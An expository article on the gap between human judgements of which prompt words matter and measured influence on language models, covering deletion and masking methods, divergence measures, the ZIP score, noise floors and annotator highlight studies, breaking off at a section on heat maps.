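# Human judgement of which words in a prompt influence a language model

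## Three meanings of "important word"

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and people steer it with a prompt, the text they give it to work from. One of the best-known prompts is the sentence "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added it to arithmetic word problems. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems, MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on another, GSM8K. The choice of sentence mattered, since the model got only 13.1% of the MultiArith problems right when they added "It's a beautiful day" instead.

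So some of the words in the sentence affected the output. *Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) asked whether "think" or "step-by-step" has more influence. Most readers can form a view by looking at the sentence, but testing that view on a particular model takes an experiment, and the experimenter must first decide what "important" means.

The sentence's effect depends on what the model would do without it. It matters less for some models than it did in 2022, because many now write out their reasoning unasked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested a commercial flagship model on competition mathematics with its built-in reasoning mode off. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over asking for the answer alone. The gain was 16.0 points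 over a baseline in which the experimenters began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, leaving it no room to reason.

### Tokens, probabilities and chance

A model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Readers think in words, so comparing them with a model requires choosing a unit. Gohari Sadr and colleagues split their prompts at the spaces, which makes "step-by-step" one word. Kojima and colleagues had written the phrase without hyphens, which the same rule would count as three words.

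At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has already produced. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. Partway through an answer, the model had written "While they are not a". The most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%, and "significant" had 12.1%.

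The software can either pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. In the example, sampling would produce "complete" about one time in seven and "significant" about one time in eight. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely token.

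Even then the output can vary, as Anthropic's *Glossary* notes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied.

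If deleting a word changes the answer, the word may not be the cause, because the original prompt might have given the new answer on a second try. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore also ran the unchanged prompt repeatedly, and counted a word as significantly important only if editing it changed the outputs more than repetition did. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that a model may react to any edit, including one that leaves the meaning alone.

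### What an attribution method is for

An attribution method gives each word or token of the input a score for its contribution to the output. People usually want these scores because they use models to support decisions and, as *DeltaTrace* (2026) argues, need to know what information the models rely on. Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) also had prompt writers in mind in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*. They took system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's messages, replaced one word at a time with an underscore, and recorded how the length, readability or topic of the answers changed. A word can matter a good deal for length and hardly at all for topic, so even within this one method, a word's importance depends on which property of the answer is measured.

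*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes the same point with a translation. A model is translating an English sentence about a black dog into French. It has written "Le chien est", and the next word is "noir". The French words already written explain much of why "noir" was a likely next word, but the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. The same attribution method will produce different scores depending on which of these is being explained, and both sets of scores can be right.

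### One prompt, three rankings

"Important word" has at least three meanings in this field, and much of the confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

Task relevance is whether a word carries information needed to do the task correctly. It depends only on the task, so one can determine it without running a model. Perceived importance is how much a given person says a word matters. Measured influence is how much a model's output changes when an experimenter removes, masks or replaces the word. Researchers use several formulas to calculate it, and each result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of edit tested.

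A short arithmetic prompt, invented here for illustration, shows how the three can come apart:

> Would you be so kind as to solve the following question? Tom has 3 apples and he buys 2 more. How many apples does he have now?

The "3" is the easy case because nobody can get to 5 without it, any reader would mark it, and a model's output will normally depend on it. Jiang and colleagues have evidence for the last point. For each GSM8K problem, they found the prompt word with the greatest measured influence on the response and blanked out the model's stored representation of it. Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 44.2%. They think the most plausible reason is that the top-ranked word was often a number or something else the calculation needed.

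The polite opening holds no information about apples, but it is the first thing a reader sees, and people who write prompts disagree about whether politeness helps. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) added this same opening to multiple-choice questions in six subjects and compared it with neutral and insulting versions on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Rudeness lowered accuracy in some humanities subjects for the GPT and Llama models. Once they pooled the subjects, the effects of tone shrank and mostly lost statistical significance. The earlier studies they summarise had conflicting results. One found that rude prompts generally hurt accuracy, while in another GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The models in the 2025 comparison are small by current standards, and they could reply only with a letter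 from A to D. Politeness might well change the wording of a longer answer without changing whether it is correct. Still, a reader who thinks the polite phrase matters much for getting the sum right is probably overrating it.

The word "and" has almost no task relevance, since replacing it with a full stop leaves the problem the same, and few readers would pick it out. Yet deleting an "and" changed the most likely next word in a sentence that Qwen-3.5-4B had broken off at "not a". When Jiang and colleagues deleted the "and" 17 words earlier and changed nothing else, the probability of "complete" dropped from 14.4% to 8.5%, which put it behind "significant" at 12.1%. Asked whether the deletion would change the next word, the same model answered that it would not.

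That "and" was in the model's own half-written answer, and the two leading words were already close. In the apples example, the model would very likely reach 5 with or without the "and", though its phrasing might change. But the pattern also appears in prompts. Jiang and colleagues looked for prompt words that strongly influenced the response but that the model judged unnecessary, and found mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. Some of this is an artefact, because their instructions to the model said that common words such as "and" are almost always filler. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) provides cruder evidence that these words matter, finding that deleting punctuation and basic function words from the input consistently lowered performance. Because that experiment removed such words wholesale, it doesn't show how much any single "and" contributes.

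Even careful studies mix these meanings. Gohari Sadr and colleagues define a word's importance by its effect on the model's performance, but they asked the 15 people in their survey to choose the words they considered most important for solving a task. The answers are perceived importance, and the participants were judging task relevance. A participant could answer the survey question correctly and still fail to predict which words affect the model's performance.

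### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that people misjudge which words influence a model has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that human ratings do not establish which words the model used, and the strong version is that people are usually wrong about this.

The weak form needs little evidence. A rating records what a reader thinks, and producing it doesn't involve the model. A few clear cases in which readers and measurements disagree are enough to show that the gap is real and not just logically possible. The weak form would hold even if people's choices matched the measured influence of words almost perfectly for one model on one kind of task, because we could discover the match only by measuring the influence, and the match might not carry over to the next model.

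The strong form is a claim about frequency, so a collection of striking examples cannot support it. Supporting it requires a fair sample of prompts and words, raters who are answering a question about the model rather than the task, a sound measurement to compare their answers with, and a decision about what counts as wrong. In a 20-word prompt where three words have real influence, a person who calls all 20 unimportant is right about 17 but misses the three that matter. Another person who names the most influential word and four that have no influence scores well if the rule is to find the top word, but poorly if wrong picks count against them.

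The weak and strong forms require very different evidence, as one result from Jiang and colleagues shows. They took 150 words whose deletion had changed the model's top prediction and asked annotators whether each was superfluous to the step of reasoning in which it appeared. The annotators called 87% of them superfluous. This supports the weak form, because a word that looked dispensable to a reader could still change the model's next word. It provides very little evidence about the strong form, because the annotators were judging the reasoning, not forecasting the output. The annotators were also three of the paper's co-authors, and each word received only one label. Finally, the sample contained only words that the model had already classified as making no difference, so it excluded any influential words that both the model and a reader would have recognised.

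People often act on such judgements when they write prompts, polishing the words that look decisive and treating the rest as interchangeable. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found a case where this goes wrong. Their prompt told GPT-4o mini to feel free to ignore "irrelevant" information, and when they changed that word to "unrelated", the model overlooked numbers spelled out as words and made calculation errors. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, advises trying several quite different wordings.

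When an auditor reads through a prompt and picks out the words that ought to sway a decision, the result is a list of words that would sway the auditor. Auditors may also be tempted to use this method because it is quick.

The problem is hardest to see when people grade explanations. Suppose one attribution method highlights "3" and "2" in the apple problem and another highlights "and". If graders reward agreement with the words a person would have chosen, they will prefer the first method, but they are scoring plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Whether the first method is also better on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, depends on how the output changes when "and" is removed.

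## How the influence of a word is measured

To find out whether a word influences a model's output, an experimenter deletes the word or swaps it for another, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old. The comparison can be between whole answers, single features of the answers or the model's output probabilities. The result depends on both the edit and the comparison, so the same word can rank high on one measure and low on another.

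### Deleting, masking and replacing

Leave-one-out is the simplest procedure. The experimenter deletes one word, records how the output changes, then restores the word and moves on to the next. A 20-word prompt requires 21 versions, the original and one for each deleted word.

Deleting a word also moves every later word up one place and often breaks the grammar, and the model may be reacting to those changes. Masking puts a placeholder in the gap, which keeps the later words in position but still leaves an odd sentence. Hackmann and colleagues used an underscore. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which scores the tokens in a model's written reasoning, uses a padding token, a filler that normally carries no content.

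Replacing a word keeps the sentence natural, but it tests the effect of a particular substitution instead of the word's absence. If an experimenter deletes the "3" from the apple problem, nobody can solve it. Changing "3" to "4" gives a solvable problem with a different answer, while changing it to "three" should give the same answer. The "3" could look decisive or irrelevant depending on the edit.

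Different edits sometimes give similar results. Jiang and colleagues normally delete words, but as a check they left each word in place and set the model's stored representation of it to zero. Among the words that the model itself classed as unnecessary, the most influential one was the same under both edits on 90.3% of GSM8K questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and on 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B, another small open model. This compares only one word per question, so the rest of the rankings could differ more.

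Instead of editing the prompt, some researchers read the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much it draws on each earlier token. Jiang and colleagues found that words whose deletion changed the model's top prediction received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. But attention was a poor indicator of what a word contributed. When they blanked out the 5% of prompt tokens with the most attention, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.6% to 76.1% for Gemma-3-27B and rose from 74.9% to 77.3% for Qwen-3.5-9B. The attention weights of many commercial models are also private, which is one reason Hackmann and colleagues give for working with edits.

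### Scoring the answers

The method of Hackmann and colleagues needs nothing from the model except its answers. They start with a system prompt such as "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python", combine it with a user's question and collect several answers. Then they mask "Answer", collect several more, and do the same for each remaining word. A scoring function turns every answer into a number, and the importance of word *k* is

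$$w(k) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|f(m(s,u_j)) - f(m(s_k,u_j))\right|$$

Here *s* is the system prompt, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the same prompt with word *k* masked, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is one of *M* user messages. *m* is the model's answer, *f* is the scoring function, and *N* is the number of answers the experimenters collect for each combination. The formula gives the average gap between the scores of answers to the original prompt and answers to the masked one.

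The scoring functions covered length, readability and topic. If *f* counts words, a *w(k)* of 30 means that answers with and without the word differ in length by 30 words on average. The absolute value removes the direction of the difference, so the reader can't tell from *w(k)* which answers were longer.

More seriously, the absolute value also gives a positive score to words that have no influence. The experimenters ran the models at temperature 1, so two answers to the same prompt will usually differ in length. If the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 words, two answers differ by about 23 words on average, and a word with no influence will score about 23. Hackmann and colleagues collected three answers per combination and suggest five for more reliable scores, but extra answers only make the 23 more stable. They would bring it towards zero only if one averaged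 the lengths for each prompt before subtracting.

The scores still carry some information. When the experimenters added instructions such as "Give a detailed answer" to the system prompts, instructions with a larger overall effect tended to contain a word with a higher score. The correlation was positive for every combination of model, dataset and scoring function, although there were few results for Llama2-13B, one of the two models.

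### Comparing next-token distributions

An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities has no need to sample answers, and most of the noise disappears. What remains is to say how far apart two distributions are. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

*P* is the distribution under the original prompt, *Q* is the distribution under the edited prompt, and *y* ranges over the possible outputs, which for a next-token distribution are the tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence is the average, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's original probability to its new one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

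A number in nats means little by itself, but it does limit how much any answer's probability can have moved. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, for this purpose:

$$|P(S) - Q(S)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

*S* can be any answer or group of answers, such as all the correct ones. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the edit changed the chance of a correct answer by at most 10 percentage points. The same paper compares the distributions at the point where the final answer begins, so a word that affects only the phrasing before that point gets a low score.

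KL divergence has two awkward features. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it becomes infinite if the edited prompt gives zero probability to something that was possible before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

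It gives the same value in either order and cannot exceed the logarithm of 2, about 0.69 nats.

Jiang and colleagues applied this measure to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For each word the model had written, they deleted the earlier words one at a time and computed

$$D_{t,k} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, C_t),\; P(\cdot \mid x, C_t^{\setminus k})\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *C<sub>t</sub>* is everything the model had written before word *t*, and the second context is the same text without the word *k* places back. One might expect the most recent words to matter most and the effect to fade with distance. In the two examples they plot, the divergence instead jumps at particular words, some of them far back. The full analysis is expensive, since every word needs a separate test for each word before it. A 200-word piece of reasoning takes 19,900 tests.

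### What happened when the "and" went

The earlier example, in which deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5% and left "significant" as the top prediction at 12.1%, came from this analysis. Jiang and colleagues call "and" a pivot word here because deleting it changes the top prediction, and either the old or the new top prediction is the word the model actually wrote. They added the second condition because a deletion can also shift probability among tokens that have nothing to do with the text.

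The change in the top prediction makes the effect look larger than it is. "Complete" lost 5.9 percentage points, but it led by only 2.3, so a much smaller loss would also have made "significant" the top prediction. If the lost 5.9 points were spread proportionally over all the other words except "significant", the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be about 0.004 nats, less than 1% of the maximum. A big shift can also leave the top prediction unchanged. If a deletion lowers the leading word from 95% to 60% and a single rival gains the difference, the divergence is about 0.10 nats, more than 20 times as large, but the deleted word is not a pivot word.

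If the software always picks the most likely token, deleting "and" changes the next word every time. If it samples, "complete" will appear eight or nine times in 100 instead of about 14, and someone reading a handful of outputs would probably not notice the difference.

### The probability of a whole response

A single next token is a narrow target, and most people who ask whether a word matters have the whole answer in mind. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured influence on complete responses. They had the model write its response once, taking the most likely token at every step. Then they deleted a prompt word and computed how probable that same response would have been, token by token, under the shortened prompt. The model writes nothing new in this second step, since the experimenters supply the response and only read off the probabilities. The average is

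$$L(p) = \frac{\log P(r_1 \mid p) + \log P(r_2 \mid p, r_1) + \dots + \log P(r_m \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{m-1})}{m}$$

where *p* is the prompt, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>m</sub>* are the tokens of the response and *m* is their number. The influence of prompt word *k* is the change in this average when the word goes:

$$\Delta_k = |L_{\setminus k} - L_{\mathrm{full}}|$$

This takes much less compute than testing every pair of words. On Qwen-3.5-4B, scoring all the words of a GSM8K prompt took 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds to write the response.

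They treated a word as having substantial influence if Δ was at least 0.1 nats per token, which makes the typical token of the response about 10% more or less probable. Over 200 tokens these changes multiply, so the probability of the exact response changes by a factor of nearly 500 million. But a long response can be worded in countless ways, so any particular wording is very improbable to start with, and if it becomes less probable, the same solution in other words may take its place.

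The cut-off also determines how many words count as influential. For Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, 293 prompt words passed at 0.1 nats, 120 at 0.2, 39 at 0.3 and five at 0.5. A claim that a prompt contains many or few influential words therefore needs to include the cut-off.

Δ ignores direction, so a word counts as influential whether removing it makes the response less or more likely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives a token a high score when including it raises the probability of the response. Under that rule, a word that made the response less likely would score low. The better rule depends on whether one wants to find the words that led to the answer or all the words that affected it.

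The log-probability measure and KL divergence are closely related. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026), which deals with models that play characters, masks one element of the prompt and records how much the logarithm of a target response's probability falls. Multiplied by the response's original probability, that fall is exactly the response's term in the KL divergence over all possible responses. Nobody can add up the terms for every possible response, but one can estimate the total from a sample. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, do this by drawing continuations from the model under the full prompt and averaging the drop in log-probability:

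$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_j \mid p) - \log P(d_j \mid p_{-i})\big]$$

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>n</sub>* are the continuations, *p* is the prompt and *p*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the prompt without token *i*. This measure uses many continuations the model might have written, whereas Δ uses only one.

Melamed and colleagues found that the full stop can have more influence than any other token in an ordinary sentence, which would surprise most readers. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the full stop had the most influence on a small model trained on children's stories, with a score of 14.80. "Tom" scored 7.65 and "played" 2.13. In a request to Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, for the web address of a book recommendation site, the full stop scored 4.00 and "book" 1.74. They attribute this to the way such models work, since the last token can have a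 strong effect on what follows. Without the full stop, the sentence about Tom is unfinished and the model will probably finish it, so any continuation that starts a new sentence becomes very unlikely. The full stop has no bearing on what the sentence says about Tom, but it scores highest because the measure covers everything about the continuation, including where it starts.

### The ZIP score

Gohari Sadr and colleagues wanted a measure that works on commercial models and concerns the answer to a task. Their ZIP score, short for Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation, combines several edits. For each word of a prompt they create variants in which a synonym or a related word takes its place, and one in which the word is missing. They filter these variants, give the model the same problems with the original prompt and with each remaining variant, and count how often the answers disagree. In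 simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{ZIP}(w) = \frac{100}{|X|\,|V_w|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{v \in V_w}\mathbf{1}\big[a(x,v) \neq a(x,p)\big]$$

*X* is the set of problems, *V<sub>w</sub>* is the set of variants for word *w*, and *p* is the original prompt. |*X*| and |*V<sub>w</sub>*| are the numbers of problems and variants. The model's answer to problem *x* under a given prompt is *a*, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

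The experimenters' worked example uses the word "breath", with two variants left for one problem. The model's answer changes under one variant but not the other, so the score is (1 + 0)/2 × 100 = 50. Two comparisons can only give a score of 0, 50 or 100, so the experimenters used 150 problems from each dataset to get a finer scale.

A word's score is an average over its edits, so a score of 50 doesn't show which edit made the difference. Deleting the word might have no effect while replacing it with one particular synonym has a large effect, or the reverse, and the average would be the same. The filters also discard many of the deletions. If a word has lost its deletion, its score measures only the effect of substitutes, so comparing it with the score of a word that kept its deletion mixes two kinds of edit.

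A disagreement between the model's answers with and without a word is not necessarily a mistake. In an experiment on GSM8K questions, Jiang and colleagues blanked out one influential prompt word that Qwen-3.5-4B considered unnecessary. The final answer changed on 23.0% of the questions where they did so. A wrong answer became right on 13.5%, a right answer became wrong on 4.6%, and one wrong answer replaced another on about 5%. Counting disagreements would give this edit a score of 23, even though accuracy on these questions rose by 8.9 points. A high ZIP score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word helps the model.

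Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that "think" and "step-by-step" both scored high, and that which scored higher depended on the model and the task. Even within one model and one task, the order can be very fragile. On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, three words of the same prompt scored 27.66, 27.61 and 26.44.

A rough calculation shows how close the three scores are. If each word had ten variants, its score would rest on 1,500 comparisons across the 150 problems, and one changed answer would move it by 0.07 points, which is more than the gap between the first two words. The third word is 1.22 points behind the first, or about 18 answers. Each score would have a standard error of about 1.2 points if the comparisons were independent, and a larger one in practice because variants of one word on the same problem will often go wrong together. But the three words were tested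 on the same problems, so the differences between their scores are less noisy than the individual scores. Only a direct test between the words could show whether the order is real.

The scores are also old. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at this kind of problem. A model that gets nearly every problem right regardless of wording rarely changes its answers, so its ZIP scores would probably be lower overall.

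### The noise floor

A ZIP score means little without the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated. A score of 27 would be strong evidence that a word influences the model if repeating the unchanged prompt changed the answers to 2% of problems, but very weak evidence if it changed 25%.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues, who ran their models at a temperature of 0.5, used a rank-sum test to compare the edited prompts with re-runs of the original. The test ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether those from the edited prompts rank higher than chance would explain. If two words both have significant effects, the test does not show which has more influence. When an experimenter tests 20 words at the usual 5% level, about one will appear significant by chance even if none has any influence.

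Counting changed answers works for multiple-choice questions and sums, but not for open-ended answers, which differ in some detail on almost every run. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, handle this by comparing whole collections of answers. They sample many answers to the original prompt, 40 in their example code, and as many again after replacing one word with a close synonym. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. Two answers that recommend the same treatment in a different word order should count as nearly the same.

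The difference between the two collections is their energy distance:

$$E = 2\,\bar{d}(Y,Y') - \bar{d}(Y,Y) - \bar{d}(Y',Y')$$

*Y* is the set of answers to the original prompt, *Y′* is the set of answers to the edited one, and *d̄* of two sets is the average distance between an answer from the first and an answer from the second. The formula subtracts the spread within each set from the distance between them. If the answers to the original prompt vary widely, the distance between the sets has to be larger for *E* to be large.

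To test whether a given *E* could be due to chance, they shuffle the 80 answers, split them into two new sets of 40 and compute *E* again. They repeat this 500 times to see which values occur when the grouping is random. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced an *E* at least as large as the original. The method doesn't assume that the answers follow any particular distribution, but it requires many answers. A 60-word prompt with three synonyms per word needs 7,200 in addition to the first 40.

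The final p-value for a word is the average of its synonyms' p-values, which can hide an effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and another has 0.3, the average is about 0.15 and the word fails the test, even though the first synonym changed the answers well beyond what chance would explain.

One of Rauba and colleagues' examples concerns a patient with breathlessness and swollen legs. The method highlights the five words with the largest effect on the model's recommendations, but none of the five is significant at the 5% level. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign of stability and add that the highlighted words are the ones a user would expect. The stability may be real, but 40 answers per prompt could also be too few to detect a modest effect. The fact that the words look sensible is not evidence about the model, because some words will always rank highest even if none has an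 effect, and these five may be there by chance.

Noise may also partly explain another result from Rauba and colleagues. They ranked the words of a prompt by influence for seven models and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 0.44 for the best pair, and slightly below zero for several pairs. They conclude that different models are sensitive to different words. That is plausible, but rankings that were mostly noise would also disagree, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated until they had sampled enough answers. Ranking the words twice with the same model would help separate the two explanations, because if those two rankings didn't match, there would be little reason to expect either to match another model's.

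Measures that use the model's probabilities directly mostly avoid this problem, because the same prompt gives almost the same distribution each time. But deleting almost any word changes the probabilities slightly, so an experimenter with precise enough numbers will find that every word has some influence, and must decide how much is enough to count.

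## What people report when they rate words

Researchers who study perceived importance have phrased their question in several ways, and the words people pick depend on the phrasing.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose the task is to decide whether this invented film review is positive or negative:

> The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the film is never dull.

Annotators, the people who label or highlight text for researchers, could face any of four questions about it.

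| Question | Answer for this review | What the answers can measure | How to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words support the right answer? | "superb", "never dull" | What readers regard as the evidence in the text | Show other readers only those words and see if they get the answer |
| Which words would help you do the task? | Above all "never" | Readers' forecasts of their own performance | Remove a word and give the text to new readers |
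| Which words would change the model's output if removed? | Unknown without running the model | Readers' beliefs about the model | Remove the words and run the model |
| Which words does this display mark as important to the model? | The ones with the darkest colour, perhaps "plot" | How well the display conveys its scores | Compare the answers with the scores behind the colours |

"Superb" supports the verdict, but a reader could still get the answer from "never dull" without it. Removing "never" is worse, because the review would then call the film dull. The model might depend on something else, perhaps even the full stop, as in the experiments of Melamed and colleagues.

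The survey by Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked about the task, and so did the six annotation projects whose instructions Tan (2021) compares in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*. But the projects' instructions differed. One project on film reviews asked annotators for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for every word that reflected the sentiment. For some tasks, one of the possible answers has no evidence to highlight. For example, no particular words show that a comment isn't a personal attack.

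What people highlight also depends on whose view they are asked about. In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020), people highlighted passages in the same news stories to show what the story's author believed about a suspect's guilt and how a reader would perceive it. The highlights for the author's belief tended to be shorter.

Researchers can test whether the words people mark as relevant are enough to answer a question. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, participants marked the words in a passage that were relevant to a question. At least a week later, they saw only the marked words and chose among four answers. They got 73.41% right, against 25% for guessing. Some may have remembered the passage, but the result suggests that the marked words were usually enough. It doesn't show that people needed every marked word, or that a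 model would use the same ones.

### Changing the instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the instructions to annotators matter. They chose 100 items with easy, unambiguous answers from each of two datasets: SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and CoS-E, which contains multiple-choice questions about common sense. They told the annotators the answer and asked them to mark the important words in the review or question. Three people annotated each item under each instruction.

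Careful annotators were hard to find. Chiang and Lee recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where workers have an approval rating based on their earlier work. When they accepted anyone rated above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although the instructions said such work would be rejected. Raising the threshold to 95% cut this to about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or seemed to choose at random. For the comparison of instructions, Chiang and Lee therefore hand-picked workers who had done well on trial tasks.

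They compared seven instructions. Four were vague, asking for the "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more used the "parts, support" wording and added four worked examples, which marked as few words as possible in one instruction and whole phrases in the other. The last gave an operational definition, telling annotators to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

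The table gives the average share of words that annotators marked, and the share of marked words that were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is").

| Instruction | SST-2: marked | SST-2: stop words | CoS-E: marked | CoS-E: stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, support | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words, critical | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| Parts, support | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
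| Parts, critical | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Parts, support, with short examples | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Parts, support, with long examples | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |
| Removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

In a 20-word review, annotators would mark about nine words after seeing the long examples and about four under the removal instruction. Results also differed between the vague wordings, but without a consistent pattern. Changing "support" to "critical" made people mark fewer individual words in SST-2 and more in CoS-E.

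Chiang and Lee conclude that examples can steer annotators, because the long examples produced longer highlights than the short ones. But even with the short examples, people marked slightly more words than under the same instruction without examples.

Chiang and Lee measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two annotators make identical choices and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On SST-2, annotators agreed most under the removal instruction and much less under the others, with or without examples. Agreement between people given different instructions was mostly poor. On CoS-E, most of these patterns disappeared and agreement was higher overall, perhaps because the questions were shorter and people differ less in common sense than in taste in films. The evidence that a precise instruction improves agreement therefore comes from 100 sentences about films, though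 such an instruction reduced the number of marked words in both datasets.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Under the removal instruction, they predicted the effect of removing words, but the experiment did not remove the words to see whether readers became less confident. The annotators also already knew the right answer, so they had to imagine how sure they would have been without knowing it.

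Chiang and Lee expected people to highlight few stop words under this instruction, since removing one should rarely change a reader's answer. Even if that is true of readers, Jiang and colleagues found that stop words can influence a model. An instruction that gives cleaner data about people could therefore make their highlights a worse guide to which words influence the model.

Chiang and Lee's removal wording avoids one misunderstanding, which is why *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) adopted it. The paper gives the example of a CoS-E question about where one finds the most leaves, with the answer "forest". Annotators told to mark "evidence" might look for proof that forests have more leaves than fields, which the question doesn't contain.

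### Disagreement over highlights

People who receive the same instruction still mark different words. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement for two collections of social media posts, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. In HateXplain, where three annotators judged whether English posts were normal, offensive or hateful, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. In HateBRXplain, where two experts judged Portuguese comments about politicians, alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlighted words, so the experts disagreed more about which words made a comment offensive than about whether it was offensive.

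Researchers often combine the highlights by majority vote. With three annotators, a word that one person marked then looks the same as a word that nobody marked. Muscato and colleagues also tried keeping a graded score for each word, which preserves this difference.

Agreement can be much higher on easier tasks. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for SST-2, where words such as "excellent" and "terrible" stand out. But its two annotators were checking highlights that a language model had produced, and people who start from the same highlights will probably agree more than people who start from unmarked text.

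Some disagreements are only about where a highlight should end. For *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), annotators marked faults in research papers, including unsupported claims. For the same claim, some marked only "In contrast to most prior work" and others continued to the end of the sentence. They had found the same fault, but a score based on shared words would count much of the longer highlight as disagreement.

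People working from the same explanation can still mark different words. In the e-SNLI dataset, annotators explained whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first and highlighted the relevant words. *LiTEx* (2025) gave two new annotators the explanations for 201 of these pairs and asked them to highlight the supporting words. The new annotators' highlights had an overlap of 0.889 with each other, where 1 means identical highlights, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights.

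A highlight may also contain words that the annotator doesn't consider important. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators highlighted words and explained their answers in writing. On average, the explanations mentioned 57% of the highlighted words. Many annotators marked a whole clause and then discussed a few words of it. Counting every marked word as a judgement of importance would overstate how many words they considered important.

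### Reading a heat map

A heat map colours each word by the score an attribution method gave it, usually with darker colours for higher scores. Reading a heat map should be easier than judging importance, because the colours already show the scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people simply read the scores off the colours.

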